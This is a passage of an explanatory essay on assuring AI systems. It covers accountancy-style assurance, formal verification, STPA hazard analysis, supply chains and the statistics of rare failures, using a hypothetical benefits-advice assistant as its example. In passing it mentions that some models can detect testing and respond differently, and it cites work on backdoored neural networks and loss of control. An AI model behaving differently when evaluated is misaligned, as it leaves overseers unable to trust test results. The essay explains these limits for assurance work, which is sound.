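# Assurance of complex and scalable AI systems by developers and governments

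## What assurance is and what it requires

Assurance means measuring and evaluating a system or organisation against criteria, and reporting the result so that other people can decide how far to trust it. The practice comes from accountancy, where independent accountants examine a company's books for investors who cannot do so themselves. Cyber security and quality management later adapted it, and governments, companies and researchers are now trying to extend it to artificial intelligence (AI). The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. Measuring means gathering data on how a system performs and documents on how its makers designed and manage it. Evaluating means comparing those findings with agreed benchmarks. These benchmarks are essential, and the government warned that without standards "we have advice, not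 assurance". Communicating means giving the results to the people who rely on the system, in a report, on a dashboard or perhaps one day through a certificate.

Four other terms overlap with assurance. An evaluation is a test or study of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and its results can serve as evidence for assurance. An audit is a structured check of whether claims or practices meet stated criteria, carried out by someone not responsible for them. Certification is an independent body's attestation that a product, service, organisation or person has passed tests against an objective standard. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable AI models.

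Not everyone uses the words this way. When the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed methods for assessing the risks of AI in *AI assurance?* (2023), it found no common vocabulary. "Audit" causes the most confusion. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) treat an audit as an examination of a system's outcomes, usually after release and usually to find faults. For them, assurance also covers the process that produced the outcomes, continues through the whole life of the system and aims to improve it. They say they borrow the distinction from accounting, but the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), a national edition of an international text, treats an audit as the more thorough of two grades of assurance, applied to past financial information. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and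 colleagues (2026), calls for "audits" of leading AI companies that would include governance records and staff interviews, most of which Kim and colleagues would class as assurance. Calling an AI system "audited" therefore conveys very little unless the reader knows what the auditor examined and which criteria the auditor used.

### Justified trust

The most cited account of what assurance is for comes from *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body since renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The paper is mainly a plan for a market in assurance services, but it also distinguishes trust, which is whether people rely on something, from trustworthiness, which is whether that thing deserves to be relied on.

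Trust in a system is justified only if the system deserves it. People who trust an unreliable system run risks they don't know about. People who avoid a reliable system lose its benefits, a harm that is much harder to notice. The CDEI feared that both would happen at once, with risky systems in use while organisations hesitated over useful ones.

One consequence is that assurance can succeed by making people trust a system less. If the system is bad, a good assurance report ought to put buyers off. This separates assurance from marketing, at least in principle. (In practice the CDEI saw a danger of "ethics washing", where companies commission checks selectively, for the sake of their reputation.)

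Justified trust requires solving two problems. One, which the CDEI called the information problem, is finding out reliably and consistently whether a system is trustworthy. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports a survey of 1,347 business leaders in which only 44% agreed that they felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI systems complied with existing UK regulations. The figure measures confidence, so some of the other 56% may well run compliant systems. They would still have the information problem, because a company that can't show that it complies can't reassure a doubtful customer.

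The other is the communication problem. Evidence has to reach the people who need it in a form they can use, and those people range from engineers to members of the public with no technical knowledge. In focus groups with 35 members of the public, DSIT found that people did not always want to understand assurance in depth. They looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark, and asked for more detail only where the stakes were high. The sample is small, but the finding is plausible, since hardly anyone reads the test report behind a kettle's safety mark. Most of the public will therefore trust a mark without seeing the evidence, so its reliability depends on the quality of the examination carried out before it was awarded.

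Brundage and colleagues argue that openness alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in the most capable AI systems. Many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason (a full description of a model's security would help a thief), and many take an expert to interpret. What companies do publish rarely makes clear the conditions under which they ran a test, whether the result holds outside the test, or whether they softened or withheld bad news. If that is right, somebody has to see the private material and then tell the public something it can rely on, as financial auditors have long done.

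### The five elements of an assurance engagement

According to a list the CDEI took from accountancy, every assurance engagement needs five things: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The annual audit of a company's accounts shows how they work together.

The company's directors are the responsible party, because they draw up the accounts and answer for them. The auditor is the practitioner. The intended users are shareholders, lenders and anyone else who will rely on the auditor's report. At least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party, because otherwise the directors would only be reassuring themselves. The three parties need not come from three different organisations. *The five elements*, guidance from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, gives the example of a board that wants an independent view of operations run by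 its own managers, where the managers are the responsible party and the board is the user.

The subject matter is the company's financial position, performance and cash flows. The framework distinguishes this from the "subject matter information", which in this case is the accounts. An auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts portray the business properly, not on how well the business is doing, so a company that loses money all year can still receive a clean opinion if its accounts show the losses. Similarly, an assessor could confirm that a developer has accurately described the risks of its AI model even if those risks are high. A subject matter is appropriate only if people can identify it, evaluate it consistently and gather evidence about it.

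Criteria are the benchmarks. For company accounts they are usually a published set of accounting standards, such as the International Financial Reporting Standards. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition lists five tests that criteria must pass:

- relevance: they lead to conclusions that help the users decide something;
- completeness: they leave out no factor that could change the conclusion;
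- reliability: similarly qualified practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results;
- neutrality: they do not tilt the conclusion;
- understandability: readers will not take them in significantly different ways.

The practitioner's own expectations and experience do not count as criteria, however expert the practitioner. Users also need access to the criteria so that they can see what the verdict means. Criteria still involve choices. In the framework's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolves to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by the number of customers who buy again within three months. Both measures are reasonable, but a company could do well on one and badly on the other. Accountants have mostly settled such choices for company accounts, but the choices remain open for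 AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes technical standards for AI systems, and for assuring them, as still under development, which leaves it unclear what standards the systems or their assessors should meet.

Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, meaning relevant and reliable. Better evidence can reduce the amount an auditor needs, but more evidence may never make up for poor quality. As a rule of thumb, evidence from an independent outside source is generally more reliable than evidence from the company, so a bank's letter confirming a balance is better evidence than the finance director's word. Similarly, what the auditor observes directly is more reliable than what the auditor hears about, and a written record from the time is more reliable than a later recollection. These rules all have exceptions. For example,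 the framework notes that an independent source is of little use if it lacks knowledge of the subject, which matters for AI.

Practitioners gather evidence to reduce "engagement risk", the risk that they reach an inappropriate conclusion when the accounts are materially wrong. The framework divides this risk into three parts. Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to serious error if nobody checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent the error or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it. More and better audit work reduces only detection risk, so a company with error-prone figures and weak internal checks needs a more thorough audit to reach the same level of confidence.

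The practitioner then gives a written conclusion, for which accountants recognise two levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", the practitioner reduces engagement risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the company's internal controls are effective when measured against named criteria. For "limited assurance", the practitioner deliberately does less work and words the conclusion negatively, for example that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the controls are ineffective. These levels are far apart, but a casual reader may confuse them, so anyone reading a statement about an AI system would do well to check which one it gives. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because practitioners test samples, use judgement and rely on evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive. If the company withholds evidence that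 the practitioner needs, the practitioner cannot give a clean conclusion at either level.

When practitioners report on a process, such as a company's internal controls, their conclusion ordinarily covers only the period they examined, and they offer no view on whether the process will keep working. This limit hardly matters for past accounts, because last year's cash flows will not change, but it matters for AI systems because people who rely on one mostly want to know what it will do next.

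### First, second and third parties

"Party" has a second use in this field, which is easy to confuse with the three roles in an engagement. In first-, second- or third-party assurance, it refers to the position of whoever does the checking, as defined in *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish jointly.

First-party assurance is an organisation's assessment of itself or of something it provides, such as an AI developer's tests of its own model. An outsider's work is also first-party if they act for the organisation and under its control, like a consultant who carries out a company's internal audit. Second-party assurance comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer who inspects a supplier. Third-party assurance comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the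 product.

ISO/IEC give regulators who enforce consumer protection law and central government purchasing bodies as examples of the second party, because they represent the interests of users. By that definition, a state that tests an AI model before buying it, or to protect its public, is not a neutral third party. It has a stake, though its interests usually align with those of the people the system affects. Kim and colleagues define third parties more loosely, as any people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Their definition could perhaps include a separate department of the same company, which the ISO/IEC definition would exclude.

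The CDEI argued for third-party assurance on the grounds that the business interests of companies in the AI supply chain will often make first- and second-party assurance insufficient, since users cannot be confident that a developer's report about itself is faithful. That seems right, but the developer also knows far more about the system than anyone else, and assessors who are more distant from the developer tend to see less of the evidence. Assurance firms have told the UK government that they lack access to information about the systems they assess, sometimes because the client fears for its commercial secrets and sometimes because neither side has worked out what the assessor needs. A third party who sees little may produce an independent report that is close to worthless. Financial auditing shows that independence and access are compatible, since companies routinely open confidential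 records to their auditors under controlled terms, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

### Autonomous, complex and scalable

The CDEI thought the five elements of assurance, a method that developed around company accounts, gave the right structure for AI too. It also claimed that AI systems, particularly those that learn from data, are autonomous, complex and scalable, and that these features "pose fundamental challenges" to existing methods of assessing and reducing risk. It gave a reason for each feature, and the claim has shaped much of the later discussion.

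An autonomous system produces outputs without a person deciding each one. The CDEI worried that this makes it difficult to say which individual should be accountable when such a system causes harm.

The CDEI used "complex" in a narrower sense than the ordinary one. It meant that users, and the people a system affects, often cannot explain or understand the link between an output and its causes. A large system need not be complex in this sense. A payroll program may have millions of lines of code, yet a patient programmer can trace any figure on a payslip to a rule that somebody wrote. Even a small neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that it adjusted during training) may give an answer that nobody can trace to a rule, because nobody wrote one. Complexity makes accountability even harder, since it is hard to blame anyone for a decision whose cause is obscure.

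"Scalable" here means that one AI system can be used across many social settings and countries. People in those places disagree about what the system ought to do, so the CDEI held that scalability makes it particularly difficult to define legitimate values for it and legitimate ways to govern it. AI researchers also use "scale" for the amount of computing power and data used to train a model, and for the model's size. Scale of training can vary independently of scale of use, since a model that is expensive to train might serve a single office, while a small, cheap one might run on tens of millions of phones. Below, "scale" means scale of use unless the text says "scale of training".

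The CDEI gave each of these reasons in a clause and offered no measurements in support. None of the features is unique to AI. Autopilots act without a pilot deciding each movement, nuclear power stations are hard for most people to understand, and office software sells all over the world, yet engineers and regulators have found ways to assure all of them. These examples count somewhat against each reason taken alone, but less against the reasons combined. Engineers can usually explain a reactor's behaviour from its design, and the maker of a spreadsheet does not have to decide what counts as fair advice in different countries. The reasons also apply much more strongly to some AI systems than to others. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, says that certain assurance mechanisms can already be applied in some cases to narrower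 uses of AI, while methods for large language models (systems that learn from vast amounts of text and can then produce it) are still at a very early stage.

Suppose a government agency that pays out housing and disability benefits puts an advice assistant on its website. Claimants can ask it in their own words whether they qualify, which papers to send and when. A contractor built the assistant on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) rented from a commercial developer. The agency, the claimants and the minister all want to know whether they can trust the assistant.

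Kim and colleagues tried something similar in a public agency. They applied their assurance framework, which combines interviews of the people involved with a rubric of good practice, to a tool for allocating housing assistance. They reported that the framework was usable and revealed problems specific to the system. Their evidence is early, consisting of this trial, another on a business tool that tags documents, and six interviews with experts. The allocation tool also has one defined job, unlike the benefits assistant, which has to handle whatever a worried person types.

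The CDEI did not match its three features to the five elements of an engagement, but the match is not hard to draw.

| Feature of AI | Elements it puts in doubt | In the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The three parties | No official decides each answer, so the developer, the contractor and the agency can each disown a wrong one, and the responsible party is unclear. |
| Complex | Subject matter; evidence | Nobody can trace an answer back to a rule, so a correct answer to one question is weak evidence about the next. |
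| Scalable | Criteria; conclusion | The same underlying model serves other customers in other countries under other rules, so a benchmark or a verdict from one setting may not fit another. |

Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants framework, if the criteria for an assurance engagement do not suit the whole subject matter, the parties may look for an aspect of it that they do suit. The practitioner then examines only that aspect and makes clear in the report that the conclusion does not cover the rest. For the benefits agency, the engagement might cover only whether the assistant correctly states the current rate of one particular benefit. The law supplies the criterion, a tester can check the answers, and the agency can take responsibility for the result. There is no such criterion for whether the assistant gives good advice, and a claimant whose question falls outside the tested part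 would have no assurance about the answer.

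## Complexity: why behaviour cannot be read off from the parts

Because nobody can trace the benefits assistant's answers to written rules, the agency needs a different kind of evidence from the kind that engineers gather about conventional software. The argument runs as follows:

1. Conventional software assurance relies on a specification of what the software must do, on splitting the software into parts that engineers can check separately, and on tracing each behaviour to a cause.
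2. Learned models largely lack all three.
3. Evidence about a learned model must therefore come mainly from watching what it does.
4. Watching covers only a tiny share of the cases the model could meet.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) finds that ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, assumes engineers have completely specified a component's safety requirements and can check each stage of the design against them. For a brake controller, they might start from "slow the car when the driver presses the pedal", derive one requirement for the pedal sensor and another for the code that reads it, and test each part separately. If the brakes fail, an investigator can trace the fault back through the same steps. Plenty of office software is specified much less completely, but its developers can still look for the faulty line in the code.

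With machine learning, engineers have no full specification to start from. It is very hard to specify what a pedestrian looks like, so they train software on examples instead. According to the same paper, the training examples can't replace a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases and a training set lists only some of them. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) adds that if people could formally specify a network's whole task, they probably wouldn't need the network.

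Splitting the model up doesn't help much either. The largest neural networks have billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, but engineers don't assign each one a function. The same parameters may help to answer a question about housing benefit and to write a limerick. This also makes it hard to trace requirements through the model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that engineers can link a requirement to training data and test cases, but typically not to the element of the model that meets it. They can show that the model met the requirement in particular examples, but not that it always will.

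The second premise includes the word "largely" because learned models differ in how easily people can interpret them. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines three systems, one of which uses linear regression to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Linear regression is a weighted sum of measurements, so a statistician can read it term by term. Nobody can do that with the image generators in the same study, or with the model behind the benefits assistant.

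People use "complexity" for at least four obstacles: the opacity of a model's internals, the size of its input space, the combination of the model with tools and other agents, and the supply chain of firms behind the product. The CDEI's definition covers only opacity. Distinguishing the four is useful because they have different remedies.

### Opaque internals

Suppose the benefits assistant wrongly replies that a claimant can't get housing support because she lives with her brother. An official who made that mistake could point to the regulation they had misread. The model's developer could print every number the model computed to produce the reply, but none would be labelled "brother" or "housing". The assistant can generate an explanation on request, but that is another output of the same model and may not describe how the model produced the first.

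Interpretability researchers try to label a model's internal activity by finding patterns that accompany recognisable concepts. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes. For example, if suppressing the pattern for "shares a home with a relative" changes a reply about a claimant, the developer has some evidence that the claimant's household affected the reply. If the reply stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the household had no effect, because the model may be able to produce the same reply in another way.

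As of 2026, interpretability research can support or undermine particular claims about a large model, but it cannot fully explain why the model behaves as it does. Finding a harmful mechanism is useful evidence, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence of safety while researchers can interpret only part of the model. For the benefits agency, interpretability might help the developer diagnose a known error, but it could not show that no similar errors remain.

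### The size of the input space

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens, roughly the length of one sentence. A tester who had run a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

The figure exaggerates the practical problem, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish that no claimant would type. But if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ prompts, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Claimants also write more than one sentence, and some will paste in whole letters.

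Testing is still useful when the number of possible inputs is huge. Pollsters learn about millions of voters from a thousand of them, and the agency can likewise use a fair sample of typical questions to estimate how often its assistant goes wrong on them, though rare failures need far larger samples. The sample can't support a claim about every question, or about questions unlike those in the sample, such as one that a fraudster has carefully worded.

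With ordinary equipment, engineers can interpolate between test results. If a shelf holds 10 kilograms and also holds 50, it will hold 30. Interpolation is less reliable for neural networks, because small changes to them or their inputs can have significant effects. A claimant who writes "my partner left in March" might get a different answer from one who writes "we separated in March", so testing one wording gives the agency limited evidence about the other.

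### What a proof can cover

Formal verification replaces a sample of test inputs with a mathematical proof. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a test checks one input, while a proof covers every input in a stated region. If *f* is the system, *X* the set of admissible inputs and *ψ* the desired property, the task is to show that *ψ*(*f*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *X*. In practice, verification programs for neural networks search for a counterexample, an *x* in *X* for which the property fails. Showing that none exists proves the property.

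Such proofs can now cover a lot of ordinary code. In October 2026 the frontier developer Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), this work historically required years of expert effort. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it breaks. The team restated what those tests look for as formal properties, and Claude wrote the proofs.

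The proofs cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

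The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so 10⁹⁴ is tiny by comparison. Even an input space this large doesn't rule out proof, because programmers organise code into cases and loops, and one step of reasoning can cover every input that follows a given path. The size of the input space becomes a serious problem when a system is opaque and the verifier has no such structure to work with. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a verifier that can only feed inputs to a language model and look at the outputs must, in the worst case, try every input.

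Nobody has to trust Claude to accept these proofs, because a separate program, Rocq, checks each one and rejects any that fail. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a language model's errors can then at worst waste time and resources. But the proofs are about the libraries, and they establish nothing about how Claude itself will behave.

The same gap would exist at the benefits agency. A proof that the assistant's software never crashes would not show whether its advice is right, since a program that gives a claimant the wrong answer can also exit normally. To prove that the assistant behaves well, somebody would first have to state a criterion for good advice as exactly as the team stated "exits without a memory error".

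Even for code, the specification is a weak point. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can write code and prove it correct. They found that the reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries were arguably wrong, though CLEVER's creators had accepted all of them. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the assumptions behind it. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification, but the CLEVER audit gives their argument some independent support.

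A proof also holds only for the modelled environment. The Anthropic and Theorem proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor, and they don't cover faulty hardware. Some of these limits will probably ease. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof of a complete program's behaviour on x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more widely used.

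A neural network follows a precise sequence of arithmetic, so in principle it is possible to verify the model itself. Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. If an image classifier correctly labels a picture *x₀*, the verifier tries to prove that it gives the same label to every picture within a small distance *ε* of *x₀*. This makes sense for pictures, where slightly changing a few pixels shouldn't change the label from "stop sign" to "speed limit", but it suits language poorly. Changing one word of a claimant's question, from "brother" to "husband", may rightly reverse the answer, while rewording the whole question may leave the right answer unchanged.

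Size is another barrier. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of hidden sabotage in neural networks, reports that verifiers fail beyond roughly ten million parameters because they run out of time or produce bounds too loose to be useful. A model with a trillion parameters is a hundred thousand times larger. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a practical method for verifying a language model's output distribution, meaning the probabilities it assigns to its possible replies, and disputes the common view that sound verification of such models is infeasible. This is an advance on sampling replies and hoping that the sample is typical. The agency must still define an unacceptable reply precisely enough for a program to recognise it, and decide which questions to examine.

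Agarwal and colleagues instead replace the model with a simpler mathematical machine that existing tools can analyse. They study a model with one layer, whereas commercial models have many. Their conversion also requires the model's output for every pairing of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length. Even with a limit of two tokens each, a 50,000-token vocabulary gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ pairings.

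The agency can make more modest use of proof by moving critical work out of the model. A conventional program could calculate a claimant's entitlement from the formula in the regulations, and engineers could prove that it does so correctly. The assistant would only collect the facts and pass on the result. The assistant might still enter the wrong income, but the agency would have to rely on observation alone for less of the system.

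### Tools and other agents

Suppose the agency now lets the assistant act as an AI agent that reads a claimant's file, looks up the rules, fills in forms and sends doubtful cases to a second AI system for checking. Testing the underlying model alone would miss much of this behaviour. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what such a model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the systems it interacts with.

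Long tasks magnify small error rates. If each step of a 100-step task succeeds 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). At 1,000 steps, the figure is about 37%.

Errors may well not be independent, and this can make the overall success rate either higher or lower. Suppose one claim in a hundred has an unusual feature that makes the assistant fail on a tenth of its steps, while it never fails on the others. The average reliability per step is still 99.9%, but the share of tasks that succeed rises to about 99%, while the unusual claims almost always fail, so all the failures fall on one group of claimants.

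One error can also cause others. An assistant that misreads a date of birth at step three will fill in later fields wrongly, and a long record of earlier work may contain details that confuse it. If reliability falls to 99.5% for the second half of the task, success drops to about 74%. But an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes could succeed more often than the simple calculation suggests. The agency would have to test whole tasks, not just isolated steps, to find out how often the agent succeeds.

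Some failures also occur when no step goes wrong. Older methods of hazard analysis look for broken parts. Fault tree analysis, for example, traces a bad outcome back to the failures that caused it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) sets such methods aside because they miss hazards that arise from interactions between parts. It turns to several alternatives, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which assumes that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed (Leveson, *STPA Handbook*).

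STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The analyst looks for ways this loop could let the system enter a dangerous state. The four steps might go as follows for one hazard at the benefits agency.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is that a claimant misses money she is entitled to. The hazard is that the assistant presents an expired eligibility rule as current. Turning the hazard around gives a constraint: the assistant must present a rule as current only while it is in force. A second constraint covers what happens if the first fails, namely that the agency must detect the error and contact the people affected before their deadline to claim.
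2. **Draw the control structure.** The agency's policy team publishes rule changes on its website. The contractor copies the website into the assistant's document store, and the assistant answers from the store. Claimants rate the answers, and the ratings go to the contractor.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks of each action whether it could cause the hazard if somebody omitted it, performed it wrongly, performed it at the wrong time or kept it up for the wrong length of time. One result is that the contractor updates the document store too late when a new rule has already taken effect.
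4. **Find the loss scenarios.** The policy team believes that the assistant reads the live website, but the contractor copies it only once a week. A claimant who reads the old rule on a Tuesday doesn't know that it is wrong, gives the answer five stars and never applies.

Every part did its job. The policy team published on time, the contractor kept to its weekly schedule, and the model accurately repeated the document it was given. A test of the model would have found nothing wrong. Some easy remedies would be to have the policy team trigger an update itself or to attach an expiry date to each rule.

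In the third step, analysts describe each unsafe control action in a fixed form, which helps them to be thorough. The description names a controller, a type of action or omission, the action itself, the context and the hazard it leads to. JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025) reproduces an example from the handbook in which an aircraft's automatic brake provides a brake command during a normal take-off. The command is dangerous only because of the context, since the device is designed to brake.

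There is some evidence that the method is effective. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier detection "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight and concerns the reliability of online services, so it is only weak evidence that the method would work for AI.

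Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to reconstruct a generic frontier developer that uses AI agents for its own coding, then applied STPA and two related methods to it. They found a named controller with authority to expand a model's use before an audit, but none with authority to reduce it. Real companies may have such a controller without disclosing it. Testing the model alone, however thoroughly, would not have revealed this possible gap.

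STPA relies on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. This makes it harder to meet the accountants' demand for criteria that give reasonably consistent results, although STPA leaves a record of the judgements for others to challenge. It also requires the analyst to describe how each controller makes decisions. Nobody can do this in detail when the controller is a large language model, and Rismani and colleagues concluded that the method needs adapting for opaque models with complex outputs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) covers only a simple control system and leaves systems with several AI agents for later work. The agency can use STPA to identify where problems might arise, but not to estimate how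 often they will occur.

### The supply chain of firms

The agency in that example didn't know how often its contractor copied the website, but somebody did. This kind of complexity differs from the opacity of the model because the information exists and is spread across different organisations.

The developer knows what data it used to train the model, or at least where the data came from. The contractor knows which instructions and documents it added, and the agency knows what its guidance was meant to say. A wrong answer about housing benefit could originate with any of the three. If the developer then updates the model, the contractor may see different answers without learning what changed.

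*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) examines this problem through interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia, and a workshop with industry. It found that government bodies often understand the technology less well than their suppliers, that suppliers need stronger incentives to be open, and that the parties do not clearly agree on who should carry out which checks. Buyers were particularly worried that training data was biased or that somebody had tampered with it, while suppliers' concerns about copyright kept them from being fully transparent about its origin. The interviews were held in 2023 and concerned national security, where tolerance for error is especially low, but a benefits agency that buys from a contractor faces much the same divisions.

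Powell and Oswald's remedy relies largely on documentation. The supplier and the customer would together compile the evidence that a system meets its requirements, and contracts would oblige suppliers to disclose more. For the benefits agency, a contract could require the contractor to state how often it refreshes its documents and to give notice of any change of model. These terms cost little compared with research into how neural networks work internally. But they depend on bargaining power, and a developer with thousands of customers may see little reason to open its records to one agency's contractor.

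### Aircraft, drugs and human professionals

Nuclear power stations, aircraft, medicines and surgeons are all complex, yet people trust them with their lives on evidence well short of proof. How reassuring this is about AI depends on which of them AI is compared with.

Aircraft are the least similar to a language model. Barrett and colleagues note that traditional hazard analysis has worked best where engineers can trace failures to broken components, where most behaviour is deterministic, and where the system doesn't learn or develop new capabilities. Aircraft have largely met these conditions. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing, test it beyond that load and interpolate with confidence, because they understand the physics. They also agree about what counts as a failure, such as a crash. Independent safeguards, accident investigation and methods such as STPA, which aviation already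 uses widely, do carry over. The agency can apply these to the system in which its assistant works, even though it can't calculate the assistant's behaviour as an engineer calculates a load.

Drugs are a better comparison for the opacity of AI systems. Regulators have approved medicines whose mechanism scientists did not fully understand, because controlled trials showed that patients who took them did better than patients who didn't. This is a serious counterexample to the claim that assurance requires understanding how a system works internally. But a trial tests a fixed substance, at stated doses, for a stated condition, against an outcome that doctors can measure. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer may replace it within months. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and could respond differently, which a drug cannot do. The comparison therefore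 works best for a frozen version of a model in one narrow job. The agency could run a trial to test whether claimants who use the assistant submit more complete forms. A good result would be real evidence, but only about that version in that job.

Human professionals seem the closest comparison, since regulators license surgeons without examining their brains. Examiners test a sample of what candidates know, senior colleagues supervise them, and they are legally responsible for negligence. Several of these practices transfer well to AI. The agency could treat the assistant like a trainee, with limited duties, regular checks on a sample of its work and an instruction to refer difficult cases to an official.

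Exams transfer less well to AI systems, because they rely on long experience of how human abilities go together. A trainee who correctly explains a housing rule in twenty varied cases has probably understood it, so her supervisor can reasonably expect her to cope with an oddly phrased question. The assistant might give the same twenty correct answers and still fail on the odd phrasing, because its abilities need not go together as a person's do. Unlike a professional, the assistant also has no licence or reputation to lose.

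## Scale: why rare failures matter and are hard to rule out

A benefits official who gets one answer in ten thousand wrong might make a mistake every year or two. A model with the same error rate that answers a billion questions a day makes 100,000 mistakes a day. One agency's assistant would never answer that many questions, but the general-purpose model underneath it might. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day.

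Scale of use affects assurance in three ways. Failures too rare to appear in a test happen daily when a system is widely used. Many customers use the same model, so one flaw recurs across all of them. A single system also has to satisfy people in many places with different laws and values.

### The rule of three

If each use has the same chance *p* of failing, then *Q* uses produce *Q* × *p* failures on average. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula to argue that models with similar benchmark scores can produce vastly different numbers of failures in use. For example, a model that fails once in 10,000 uses and one that fails once in 100,000 would both probably get full marks on a 500-question test. At a billion uses a day, the first would fail about 100,000 times a day and the second about 10,000 times.

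To see what full marks do establish, suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

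*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests and credits its formal treatment to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, so the true rate may be much lower, or zero.

Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. At a billion uses a day, that bound still allows up to 300,000 failures a day. To support a claim of fewer than ten a day, the tester needs about 300 million tests without a failure.

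| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at a billion uses | Work to mark the answers, at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | about a month |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 | about 9 years |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 | about 2,800 years |

(The last column assumes one person working 1,800 hours a year.) All of those tests must pass. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 470 million tests to support the same claim.

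More modest claims need far fewer tests. If the benefits assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, the same 10,000 clean tests put an upper limit of about three a day on its failures, which the agency might well accept. Kaur, who works for a security company, uses this kind of calculation to defend benchmarks against critics who call them nearly worthless. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row. But a model that fails once in a thousand uses has about a 73% chance of getting through StrongREJECT, a widely used set of 313 harmful requests, without a failure.

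### What the rule assumes

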